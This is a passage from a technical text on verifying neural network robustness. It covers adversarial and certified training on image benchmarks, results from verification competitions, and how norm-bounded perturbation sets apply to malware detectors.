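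MNIST can tolerate a large L-infinity radius because its pixels are nearly all black or white. After a change of 0.3, a white stroke is still at least 0.7 and the black background is at most 0.3, so the digit remains readable. The radius must stay below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every pixel of any image mid-grey. A 3 and an 8 can then become the same grey image, which no classifier can label correctly for both.

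Photographs need smaller radii because their classes can depend on slight differences in shade. ImageNet's images also have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10's, so an L-infinity perturbation of the same radius can change many more values.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead reduces the average of the worst loss in each image's perturbation set. Nobody can compute that worst loss exactly for a large network, so the training program uses an attack to estimate it:

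1. Take a batch of training images and run an attack, usually PGD, against the current network.
2. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then repeat with the next batch.

The program has to generate new counterexamples for each batch because the network may classify earlier ones correctly once its weights have changed. A ten-step attack needs ten gradients per batch before the one that adjusts the weights, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as training without attacks.

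Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. If the attack used in training is weak, the network may learn to defeat that attack but remain vulnerable to a stronger one, so researchers evaluate the trained network with AutoAttack.

RobustBench, the public ranking of defences, lists a robust accuracy of 59.53% at 8/255 for a 2019 CIFAR-10 network trained with extra unlabelled images. The network classified 89.69% of unperturbed images correctly, according to a partial copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, on Nicholas Carlini's website. AutoAttack therefore found counterexamples for about 30 of every 100 test images, in addition to the 10 the network already misclassified.

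Other entries from 2019 to 2022 in that part of the table have robust accuracies between 58.09% and 60.27% and accuracies on unperturbed images between 86% and 90%. Higher robust accuracy does not always come with higher accuracy on unperturbed images. A network trained with ten million extra synthetic images had 60.27% robust accuracy, less than one percentage point above the 2019 network, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was lower, at 86.68%.

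Later networks improved on these figures. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that tracks published results, lists a 2021 network at 66.1% and two 2023 networks at 70.7% and 71.1%, all at the same radius and under AutoAttack. The page lists only these three networks, so 71.1% may not be the current record. It also leaves out accuracy on unperturbed images.

All of these are upper bounds on the true share of robust images. According to RobustBench's notes, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the ranking mostly covers defences that improve measured robustness, and the notes refer readers elsewhere for verified robustness. The ranking covers L-infinity and L2 perturbations and common corruptions such as blur, but not L1 perturbations. Comparisons at an L1 radius of 12 therefore depend on individual papers, such as Croce and Hein's, which tests 12 CIFAR-10 networks.

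### Training for a proof

Certified training replaces the attack with a verifier. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on the correct class's score and upper bounds on the other classes' scores over the whole perturbation set, then trains the network on those bounds. If the correct class's lower bound is higher than every other class's upper bound, the network is provably robust at that image.

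The worked network shows why this makes proofs easier and what it costs. Give its second ReLU an adjustable weight v between 0 and 1:

m = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) - v·ReLU(x1 - x2).

With v = 1, this is the original network. Over the L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 around (1, 1), the true smallest margin is 0.4 for every v in this range, so adversarial training on that point does not change v. The interval bound on the margin, however, is 0.4 - 0.6v, so certified training lowers v until the bound is well above zero.

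Suppose the training data also includes the point (1.5, 0.2), which belongs to class B. At that point, A scores 0.7 and B scores 1.3v, and the network has to give B the higher score.

| v | Interval bound around (1, 1) | A's score minus B's at (1.5, 0.2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.2 | -0.6 | No proof, but B is correct |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | -0.08 | Proof, and B is correct |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Proof, but the network outputs A |

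A weight between about 0.54 and 0.67 satisfies both requirements, but at radius 0.4 no weight does. The interval bound becomes 0.2 - 0.8v, which is positive only when v is below 0.25, and then the network misclassifies (1.5, 0.2). Branch and bound showed earlier that the original network was already robust around (1, 1) at radius 0.4. Certified training would therefore make the network misclassify (1.5, 0.2) only so that interval arithmetic could prove this robustness.

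In a real network, interval training pushes many weights at once towards values that keep the ranges narrow. This leaves the verifier with smaller errors to resolve, but it also limits how sharply the network can distinguish similar images.

Mixed methods soften this trade-off by combining the two kinds of training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

(1 - α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from interval bounds),

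where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training. A small α lets the network keep some features that interval arithmetic handles badly, in the expectation that a stronger verifier will prove those cases after training. One of the two vision transformers that Ladner and colleagues describe gave the interval loss a weight of only 0.01.

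### Certified accuracy at 2/255 and 8/255

Kaulen measured alpha-beta-CROWN's timeouts on six networks trained with MTL-IBP, and he describes their certified accuracies as state of the art. The table gives his results for 10,000 images per network, as reproduced by Ladner and colleagues. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones to give the highest share that could be robust.

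| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
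| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has clearly lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it could still be the more robust of the two. Its range, from 60.28% to 74.61%, contains the standard network's whole range, and the verifier ran out of time before it could determine which network is more robust.

The 1,433 images left undecided for the wide network took 1,000 seconds each, or more than 16 days of computing if run one after another. Across all six networks, the undecided images took about 35 days. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if establishing the guarantees takes too much computation.

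At 8/255 the verifier left few images undecided, so we know the true robust share to within 1.4 percentage points. The 2019 network on RobustBench had 59.53% robust accuracy at the same radius, 24 points above the best certified figure here. Loose bounds account for at most 1.34 points of that gap, so nearly all of it must come from the networks themselves and from any counterexamples that AutoAttack missed.

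Training the certified networks so that a verifier could handle them reduced their accuracy. Without an attack, the standard certified network for 8/255 misclassifies 43% of images, while the 2019 adversarially trained network misclassifies about 10%. A network cannot be robust on an image it already misclassifies, so the certified network's robust share could never exceed 57.19%.

For the adversarially trained network, by contrast, 59.53% is only an upper bound, so the true figure may be lower. An engineer who needs a guarantee has to accept the less accurate network. One who only wants to make attacks harder would probably choose the adversarially trained network, which would still be ahead on both measures even if 59.53% were a sizeable overestimate.

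### What Neurify could verify in 2018

Wang and colleagues tested Neurify on four MNIST networks with between 48 and 4,804 ReLUs. They ran it on an eight-core machine without a graphics processor and allowed an hour for each property.

| Network | ReLUs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 24 units | 48 | 267 | 233 | 0 |
| Two layers of 50 units | 100 | 271 | 194 | 35 |
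| Two layers of 512 units | 1,024 | 322 | 41 | 137 |
| Convolutional | 4,804 | 91 | 476 | 233 |

The share of undecided cases rose from 0% for the smallest network to 29% for the largest. The totals don't show which network is most robust, because they combine results from several radii and the convolutional network had a different set of radii.

For the convolutional network, the 800 properties covered 100 images at each of eight radii. Neurify left 12 images undecided at a radius of 5 grey levels and 90 at 10 levels, but only 45 at 25 levels. Larger radii eventually became easier because they contained more counterexamples, which Neurify could find without a proof. Verification is hardest at radii where most images are only barely robust, or where the few counterexamples are hard to find.

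Neurify's hardest cases used perturbations of 25 grey levels, or about 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is a third of the usual MNIST radius. Attack papers were already testing much larger perturbations.

### Larger images and networks in 2026

The verification competition now includes networks with millions of parameters. The table shows how many properties four leading tools settled in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues.

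| Benchmark | Properties | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Kaulen's certified networks | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 |
| CORA's small classifiers | 180 | 152 | 152 | 150 | 151 |

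Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 properties and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet ones, with a limit of 100 seconds per property. The networks for both benchmarks have 17 to 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Their designers used CROWN bounds during training, which helps explain why networks of this size can be verified at all.

These percentages are not certified accuracies for ordinary test images, because the designers first removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, to catch tools that claim false proofs. SuperSimple, the baseline that computes bounds without splitting, found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet but proved nothing on either, so the leading tools' proofs are a good measure of what splitting adds.

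Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. It settled only 123 of 200 for the vision transformers, even at a radius of 1/255, although each has fewer than 80,000 parameters.

The two benchmarks differ greatly. Some of the VGG-16 properties let just one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 values change, and verifiers had an average of 20 minutes per property. The transformer benchmark includes only images that PGD with 1,000 restarts failed to attack and that simple bounds could not verify. Transformers also multiply values that depend on the input and use functions other than ReLU, so their bounds have more sources of error. A perfect score on 18 VGG-16 properties therefore doesn't show that verifiers can certify ImageNet classifiers in general.

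On Kaulen's networks, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 38 of 60 properties (63%). Kaulen had chosen 18 of the 60 from cases that the same tool failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and the competition allowed only six minutes per property on average. The set deliberately overrepresents hard cases, so this rate is compatible with the much higher rate on the full test sets.

On CORA's benchmark, by contrast, a tool can do well mainly by using attacks to find counterexamples. The benchmark allows about 30 seconds for each property of fairly small networks that classify images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a house-number dataset. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 152 properties, 127 of which had counterexamples, and SuperSimple settled 147.

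### Has verification improved since 2025?

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 64.5% of the CIFAR-100 properties. The 2026 competition probably used different images, so the increase to 80% that year may not reflect rapid progress. At least some properties must also have changed in a related benchmark of distorted digits, because alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 72 in both years, with seven counterexamples in 2025 and eight in 2026.

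NeuralSAT's share on CIFAR-100 rose from 56% to 68.5%, although the reports for the two years list the same version of its code. If that listing is correct, the 2026 images were easier, which may also explain much of alpha-beta-CROWN's gain. PyRAT improved from 43% to 59.5%, but only its 2026 machine had a graphics processor.

To measure progress properly, the organisers would have to run old and new versions of a tool on the same properties and hardware. Their ideas for future competitions include benchmarks designed for year-on-year comparison.

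### Robustness to one norm and then another

The accuracy figures above are all for L-infinity and imply very little about robustness to L1 changes, since each norm's ball allows changes that the other excludes. For a CIFAR-10 image, a proof of robustness at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 covers L1 changes only up to 0.031, while the usual L1 radius is 12.

Training for one norm can even make a network worse for the other. Consider two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, each with a margin of 1 at the unperturbed image. The first gives all 3,072 values a weight of 0.01. The second gives ten values a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. By the dual-norm formulas, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, each classifier fails at these radii:

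| Classifier | L-infinity radius | L1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Small weights on every value | 1/30.72, or 8.3/255 | 100 |
| Large weights on ten values | 1/10, or 25.5/255 | 1 |

The second classifier is about three times as robust to L-infinity perturbations, because an attacker gains nothing by changing the 3,062 values that it ignores. But it is 100 times less robust to L1 perturbations, since changing one important value is enough to change its output. Both pass at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, but only the first passes at an L1 radius of 12. L-infinity training penalises the sum of the absolute weights and L1 training penalises the largest absolute weight, so they can favour different weights.

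Tramèr and Boneh proved that a trade-off between robustness to different types of perturbation must exist in a simple statistical model, and observed similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained networks against several norms at once. For each training image, they ran one attack per norm, then either trained on the most damaging result or averaged the losses from all of them. Both methods multiply the computation needed for attacks by the number of norms.

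Networks trained this way were less robust to each kind of perturbation than networks trained for that kind alone. On MNIST, a network trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together reached only 50% accuracy, because the gradient masking described earlier weakened the L1 attack used in training and the network learned little about resisting stronger ones.

That failure makes the 50% hard to interpret. Part of it may reflect a real conflict between the norms, but part comes from a weak attack used before APGD-L1 existed. Hein and Croce's method enforces provable robustness for L1 and L-infinity together, which shows that the two goals are compatible at least at small radii. A good L-infinity score is no evidence of L1 robustness, so anyone who cares about both norms has to test both.

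None of the image benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe from the verification competition uses an L1 ball. The smoothing results in the previous section cover L1, but only up to radius 4.

### Do small norms measure the right thing?

A common objection to all this work is that a norm doesn't measure what people notice. Suppose a digit has a vertical white stroke 20 pixels high and one pixel wide. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, anyone would still read the same digit, but 20 pixels go from white to black and 20 from black to white. The change has an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible, and an L1 size of 40, four times the usual radius.

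Lighting causes the same problem. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 makes it only slightly brighter, but the change has an L-infinity size of 25.5/255, more than three times the usual radius, and an L1 size of 307. An L1 radius of 12, by contrast, allows four pixels to turn from black to white, which is easy to see in a 32-by-32 image. A network can therefore pass both tests and still fail when the camera moves or the light changes. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues cite cases in which minor changes in lighting or orientation caused serious errors.

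Defenders of the tests reply that small-norm robustness is a minimum requirement. At a radius of 1/255, no pixel changes by more than one intensity level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so there is no real dispute that the label should stay the same. A counterexample within that radius also violates any broader requirement that includes those small changes. The test is also exact enough for different researchers to repeat, unlike an instruction such as "allow realistic changes in weather".

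This reply is convincing for systems that face an attacker, who can search for the one harmful perturbation, but weaker for a camera that nobody is attacking. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise may cause no errors even when a search finds a counterexample for every image. A small-norm failure may therefore never occur when such a camera is in use, and training to prevent it reduces accuracy on ordinary images. A classifier that gets 43% of ordinary images wrong, as Kaulen's does, would be a poor choice for a camera whose main problems are rain and glare.

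A more constructive response is to use the same verifiers with a different perturbation set, and brightness is the easiest case. If t is the amount added to every pixel, an engineer can add a first layer that computes c + t for each pixel of the image c, and then verify the combined network for every t between -ε and ε. The property then has one input, t, instead of thousands.

In the worked network, this replaces the point (1, 1) with (1 + t, 1 + t). The second ReLU's input is then always 0, and the margin is 1 + 2t for small t. At ε = 0.3, simple interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum of 0.4, although it failed to prove the full L-infinity property at that radius. Blending an image with a blurred copy works the same way, with t as the share of the blurred copy.

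Rotation and camera movement are harder because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, handles this with a detailed 3D model of indoor scenes. Its designers calculated the range of each pixel as a camera moved or turned slightly, and the verifier had to cover the box formed by those ranges. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples for six.

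However, the movements are tiny, with examples of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees in each direction. Because the box lets every pixel vary separately, it also contains many images that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may not correspond to a real view. An engineer could cover a wider turn with many small boxes side by side, but one degree would take 2,000.

A second approach puts a trained image generator in front of the classifier. In the competition's benchmark of distorted digits, the generator takes a digit and a few numbers that describe a shear, a distortion that slants the image. The verifier checks a small ball of those numbers instead of pixel values. Six tools settled all 72 properties, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. Each proof covers slanted digits far outside any usual pixel radius, but only those the generator can produce, so the proof applies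 to the wrong images if the generator produces them badly.

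## Malware detectors

A malware detector is a classifier that labels a program malicious or benign. Some detectors also name the malware family, a group of programs developed from the same code. Before a detector can classify a program, other software converts the program into numbers, and what a norm measures depends on which numbers that software produces. Researchers who verify detectors have used three main datasets.

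| Dataset | Programs | Input to the network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious | 545,334 features, each 0 or 1 | Malicious or benign |
| BODMAS | 134,435 programs, of which 57,293 are malicious | 2,381 numbers | Malicious or benign |
| Malimg | 9,339 malicious programs | 64 × 64 grey pixels | One of 25 families |

A Drebin feature records whether an app has some property, such as a request for a particular permission. The BODMAS features include counts, such as the number of imported libraries, and calculated values, such as the entropy of the file (how random its bytes look). For Malimg, each byte of a program, a number from 0 to 255, becomes the brightness of one pixel. Programs from the same family often produce similar patterns, so an image classifier can sort them by family.

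### Norms on yes-or-no features

Suppose an app has the features (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), where 1 means a feature is present. If a new version has (1, 1, 1, 0, 1), two features have changed, each by 1. The L1 size of the change is 2, so an L1 radius of 2 lets any two features change. The L-infinity size is 1, and it would still be 1 if all five features had changed.

An L-infinity radius is therefore almost useless for these inputs. If the radius is below 1, the original app is the only valid input in the ball, because a feature can't move part of the way from 0 to 1. At a radius of 1, the ball contains every possible app, including the benign ones, so no useful detector can pass the test. A tester who used a radius of 0.1, as in image work, might prove a detector robust on many Drebin apps, but the proofs would cover only the original apps.

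An L1 bound lets the tester choose how many features may change. With 545,334 binary features, a radius of 1 allows 545,335 feature lists, few enough to run through the network one at a time. A radius of 2 allows about 149 billion.

### Allowing only additions

Removing a feature may break a program, while adding one can leave it working. An engineer can build this into the property by fixing some features and letting others only rise. Let c be the original app, P the set of absent features that its author could add, and k the number of additions allowed. The perturbation set is then

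x_i = c_i for every feature outside P,

0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 for every feature in P,

sum of x_i over P ≤ k.

Every change here is an increase of size x_i, so the L1 budget can be written as a single linear inequality. The general L1 encoding needs helper variables because changes can also be decreases.

The fixed features also make the verification problem smaller. Their contribution to each first-layer unit is constant whatever the attacker does, so a verifier can compute it once and drop those features. If an app's author can add 200 permissions, the verifier has to handle 200 inputs instead of 545,334.

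The minimum of a linear function w·x over this set is easy to compute. It is the function's value at c plus the sum of the k most negative weights in P, or of all the negative weights in P if there are fewer than k. With weights of -0.5, -0.2, 0.3 and -0.4 and two additions allowed, the function can fall by at most 0.9.

### Half a permission

The constraints above let a feature take any value from 0 to 1, because linear solvers work with continuous variables. This larger set still contains every real app within the budget, so a proof for the set covers all of them. A counterexample, however, may assign a permission a fractional value such as 0.5, which no real app can have.

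Take a detector with two absent permissions, x1 and x2, a budget of one addition and the margin

m = 0.5 - 2(x1 - ReLU(x1 - x2)).

The expression in brackets equals the smaller of x1 and x2, so the margin falls only if both permissions are at least partly present. The margin is 0.5 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only real apps within the budget. But a solver can split the budget equally between the two permissions, and at (0.5, 0.5) the margin is -0.5.

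Splitting on x1 removes the false alarm. If x1 = 0, the smaller value is 0 and the margin is 0.5. If x1 = 1, the budget requires x2 = 0, and the margin is again 0.5. Integer programming makes such splits automatically when the engineer declares the features to be integers. With other tools, someone has to check that each counterexample contains only zeros and ones.

Allowing fractional features doesn't change the minimum of a linear function when the budget is a whole number, because the solution in the previous section adds only whole features, so any looseness comes from the ReLUs.

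### Neurify on Android apps

Wang and colleagues used Neurify to test three Drebin networks against an add-only property. The property requires that adding permissions, without changing what the app does, never makes the network classify a malicious app as benign. Each network has two hidden layers. The three networks have 100, 210 and 400 ReLUs in total and classify 97.61%, 98.53% and 99.01% of apps correctly, respectively.

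Those accuracies are less impressive than they look, because only 4.3% of Drebin's apps are malicious. A program that labeled every app benign would be right 95.7% of the time. If the test apps had the same mix, a detector with 97.61% accuracy could miss more than half of the malware.

For each network, Neurify checked 100 malicious apps at five settings, with up to an hour per property. The results table labels the settings 10, 50, 100, 150 and 200, but the paper doesn't define these numbers. They could be the number of permissions that may be added, or the number of permission features the verifier allows to vary. Either way, a larger number should mean a larger perturbation set.

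The table's labels then can't be right. For the smallest network, the number of apps in the row marked "safe" rises from 0 at setting 10 to 12 at setting 200. An app that is safe under a large set of changes must also be safe under every smaller set inside it, so the number of safe apps can't rise as the setting increases.

The paper's summary table supports the opposite labelling. It gives 458 safe and 21 violated properties for the smallest network, while the rows of the detailed table add up to 21 safe and 458 violated. The totals are also reversed for the other two networks. In the appendix, a similar table for handwritten digits lists violations first and agrees with the summary, so the malware table may use the same order with the wrong labels. The version in the conference proceedings has the same labels.

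The table below gives the results with the labels swapped. Each cell lists the numbers of apps proved safe, with a counterexample, and undecided, in that order.

| Setting | 100 ReLUs | 210 ReLUs | 400 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 98 / 1 / 1 | 96 / 4 / 0 | 89 / 4 / 7 |
| 100 | 97 / 3 / 0 | 90 / 4 / 6 | 74 / 4 / 22 |
| 150 | 86 / 5 / 9 | 81 / 6 / 13 | 23 / 4 / 73 |
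| 200 | 77 / 12 / 11 | 70 / 8 / 22 | 11 / 15 / 74 |

At setting 200, between 77 and 88 of the 100 apps are safe on the smallest network, and between 11 and 85 on the largest. The ranges overlap, so the largest network may be no worse than the smallest. Neurify proves fewer apps safe on the largest network mostly because it runs out of time more often.

All 100 apps pass at setting 10 on every network, so each network must have detected all of its apps before any change. Wang and colleagues may have chosen only malware that the networks already detected, in which case the figures leave out malware that the networks miss even when it is unmodified.

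### Numeric file features

Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, used the verifiers NNV and nnenum on three small BODMAS networks. One is linear, with no hidden layer, and the others have a single hidden layer of 4 or 16 ReLUs. All three classify about 99% of programs correctly.

A single L-infinity radius is unsuitable for these inputs because some features range from 0 to 1 and others into the billions. Robinette and colleagues therefore limited the change in each feature to a percentage of its range. For a feature that ranges from 3 to 567, a radius of 0.1% allows a change of up to 0.1% × 564, or about 0.56, in either direction. The perturbation set is a box with unequal sides, which both tools accept.

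They tested 100 programs and varied which features could change. The table gives nnenum's certified accuracy at selected radii.

| Features allowed to change | Radius | Linear network | 16 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 94% | 100% |
| All | 0.05% | 61% | 71% |
| All | 0.1% | 19% | 34% |
| Discrete and continuous | 0.1% | 96% | 100% |
| Discrete only | 1% | 68% | 92% |
| Continuous only | 10% | 56% | 82% |

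On the linear network at a radius of 0.1%, certified accuracy is 19% when all features may change and 96% when only the discrete and continuous features may. Robinette and colleagues conclude that it is important to choose features for which a small change is meaningful. They are right about the principle, but a simpler explanation for the higher figure is that far fewer features can change. Going by their list of feature types, only 39 of the 2,381 features are discrete or continuous. The box of changes to those 39 lies inside the box of changes to all the features, so certified accuracy can only be the same or higher.

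The same percentage also allows very different changes in different features, because a few programs have extreme values that stretch a feature's range far beyond its typical spread. The widest range among the continuous features covers about 305 standard deviations, so a 10% radius lets that feature move by about 30 standard deviations in either direction. Limits based on the spread of ordinary programs would produce a quite different set of allowed changes.

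Here, too, the box includes fractional values that no real file can have. A radius of 0.1% moves a yes-or-no feature by a thousandth, and a count of libraries may become 12.4. The linear network has no ReLUs to approximate, so each of the 81 programs without a proof at that radius has a counterexample in the box or was misclassified from the start. Some of those counterexamples probably match no possible file, so 19% is a lower bound on the share of programs that stay correctly classified under every real change in the box.

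NNV and nnenum agreed exactly on the linear network, as expected. On the network with 16 ReLUs, NNV certified 27% of programs and nnenum certified 34% when all features could change by 0.1%. Robinette and colleagues set NNV to try 500 random inputs, then two approximate methods, and to stop if the result was still undecided, whereas nnenum refines its approximations.

Of the 100 programs, 43% were malicious, as in the dataset. Robustness for a benign program means that small changes don't cause a false alarm, which is useful but doesn't stop an attacker. The published totals combine benign and malicious programs, so they don't show what share of the malware would still be detected after such changes.

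### Programs drawn as images

Robinette and colleagues shrank every Malimg image to 64 by 64 pixels and trained one linear network and two with a convolutional layer. They checked five images from each of the 25 families at L-infinity radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Network | Verifier | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | NNV | 85% | 83% | 79% |
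| Linear | nnenum | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| Convolutional, small | NNV | 89% | 76% | 62% |
| Convolutional, small | nnenum | 94% | 80% | 66% |
| Convolutional, large | NNV | 88% | 82% | 67% |
| Convolutional, large | nnenum | 90% | 86% | 64% |

Robinette and colleagues prefer the smaller models for this dataset, arguing that they stay robust and take less time to verify. The verification times support the claim about speed. At 3/255, NNV took an average of 710 seconds per image for the large convolutional network and less than one second for the linear network. The claim about robustness is doubtful, because they attribute part of the fall in certified accuracy to timeouts.

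In the linear rows, the two verifiers' results differ by three to five percentage points at every radius. Both can compute the exact answer when there are no ReLUs, so approximation can't explain the difference. The tools may not have checked quite the same network or inputs.

Results varied far more by malware family than by network. At 2/255, NNV certified all five images on all three networks for 14 of the 25 families. It certified none on any network for Autorun.K and Swizzor.gen!I, and only two of the fifteen cases for Swizzor.gen!E. Skintrim.N had the fewest training images of any family, 55, yet passed every time, so a shortage of training images doesn't explain the low results.

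The networks may have misclassified some of these images before any perturbation. Their average recall is 96% or 97%, where recall is the share of a family's images labeled correctly and every family counts equally. Mislabeling every image in just one family would be enough to reduce that average to 96%. Without each family's accuracy on unperturbed images, we can't tell whether a zero reflects fragile predictions or wrong ones.

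The totals also don't reflect a typical sample from the dataset, because five images were tested from each family. Allaple.A, for example, makes up a third of the training images but only 4% of the images tested.

### MalBeWare in the verification competition

MalBeWare is the malware benchmark in the annual verification competition. It has three networks with about 4,000 inputs each and 50 property files, which make 150 properties. The average time limit is about 100 seconds. The organisers' 2026 report doesn't include a description from the benchmark's designers, but the sizes suggest that these are the Malimg networks. A linear network from 4,096 pixels to 25 malware families has 102,425 parameters (4,096 × 25 weights plus 25 constants), and Ladner and colleagues list the smallest MalBeWare network at 102,000.

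Most tools find the benchmark easy. These are some of the 2026 results.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 121 | 29 | 150 |
| SuperSimple | 120 | 29 | 149 |
| Vibecheck | 121 | 27 | 148 |
| NNV | 119 | 17 | 136 |
| nnenum | 79 | 8 | 87 |

SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a ReLU, failed to settle one property. Kaulen suggests treating a benchmark as largely solved when this method settles almost all of it, and MalBeWare meets that criterion. In 2025 alpha-beta-CROWN also settled all 150 properties, with 131 proofs and 19 counterexamples. If both sets of answers are right, at least ten properties must have changed between the two years, so the figures don't show that the networks became less robust.

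NNV proved nearly as many properties as the winner but found only 17 of the 29 counterexamples. It searches for them only by sampling inputs, while SuperSimple's gradient attack found all 29. The same weakness may have affected NNV's search in the 2024 study.

A newer benchmark may suit L1 better. The repository for *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (2026) contains a "boolean" classifier and code that writes VNN-LIB files. Judging by the file names, the network's inputs record which of 1,000 two-item sequences occur in a program, so an L1 radius would limit how many sequences could appear or disappear.

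### A feature list may match no program

Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues have objected to testing detectors with norm-bounded changes to a program's features, because an attacker has to change the working program itself. A perturbed feature list may match no program that runs, and a real edit may change the features by far more than a small norm allows.

A norm-bounded set can include inputs that no real program could produce, such as one with half a permission, so a counterexample from the set may be impossible. Training a network to resist it may reduce the network's accuracy for no benefit. The set can also leave out edits that an attacker could make. This is more serious because a proof about the set gives no protection against edits outside it.

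On Malimg's malware images, an L-infinity bound can include changes that break a program and exclude changes that leave it working. Suppose the resizing step averages 256 bytes of a program into each pixel. Replacing one byte shifts that average by at most 255/256 of a grey level, so a proof for an L-infinity radius of 1/255, or one grey level, covers replacing one byte in every pixel's group. Nearly all such replacements would break the program. Inserting a block of code can leave the program working, but it moves everything after it and can change many pixels by much more than one grey level, which the proof doesn't cover.

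Android features have a similar problem. Adding one software library can introduce dozens of features, so a single edit may have an L1 size of 40. Robinette and colleagues accept part of the objection, noting that an L-infinity change to a yes-or-no feature has no meaningful counterpart in the original file. They call for more work on which perturbations are meaningful.

### Sets that follow the program more closely

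Add-only sets address the objection best when the features are independent and adding one doesn't harm the program, as with an unused permission. They don't cover malware whose author also removes or disguises features.

A designer can also build a detector that malware cannot evade by adding features. The network computes one malware score and compares it with a fixed threshold. If all weights on every path from the addable features to that score are non-negative, adding features can never lower the score, so a detected program stays detected. However, none of these features can then count as evidence that a program is benign, which may cause more false alarms.

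When some changes are harder to make than others, an engineer can give each feature a cost. The budget becomes

cost_1 |x_1 - c_1| + ... + cost_d |x_d - c_d| ≤ B,

a weighted L1 ball, and a feature that nobody can change stays fixed. To minimise a linear function, a verifier spends the budget first where the function falls furthest per unit of cost. Suppose one addition lowers the margin by 0.3 and costs 1, another lowers it by 0.4 and costs 2, and the budget is 2. The verifier takes the first and half of the second, for a fall of 0.5. A real author can afford only one of them, so the true worst fall is 0.4. The bound is safe but slightly loose, and the costs themselves are a matter of judgement.

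Counting edits instead of features deals with the library problem. An engineer can give each possible edit j a switch z_j and put a layer in front of the network that turns edits into features:

x_i = 1 - ReLU(1 - c_i - (sum of z_j over the edits that add feature i)).

A feature is 1 if the original program has it or if any chosen edit adds it. The property limits the number of chosen edits, so adding a library that sets 40 features counts as one change. Existing verifiers can handle the extra ReLUs this encoding needs, but someone has to list the possible edits, and the proof covers only those on the list.

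For detectors that read raw bytes, edit distance is a more natural measure than a norm. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one file into another, so inserting one byte counts as one edit even though every later byte moves. RS-Del certifies robustness under edit distance using a form of randomized smoothing. It deletes each byte with probability q instead of adding noise, runs the detector on the remaining bytes, and takes a majority vote over many runs.

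The guarantee follows from an overlap argument like the one for uniform noise. Suppose two files are r edits apart. Each edit involves at most one byte in each file, and the two files can share their random deletions so that one draw decides the fate of both. If all r draws are deletions, which has probability q^r, the shortened files are identical. The vote share p of the leading label can therefore change by at most 1 - q^r, and the label keeps its majority if

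p - (1 - q^r) > 1/2.

With q = 0.99 and p = 0.98, this holds for up to 65 edits. Raising q to 0.999 would extend the limit to 653 if p stayed the same, but the detector would have to recognise malware from a thousandth of its bytes. As with noise, the guarantee applies only to the vote.

A limit of 65 edits, or even 653, covers small patches but not packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code. Robinette and colleagues list packing among the methods malware authors use to defeat static analysis. It can change nearly every byte of a file, and most of the features computed from those bytes, without changing what the program does.

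## Aircraft collision avoidance

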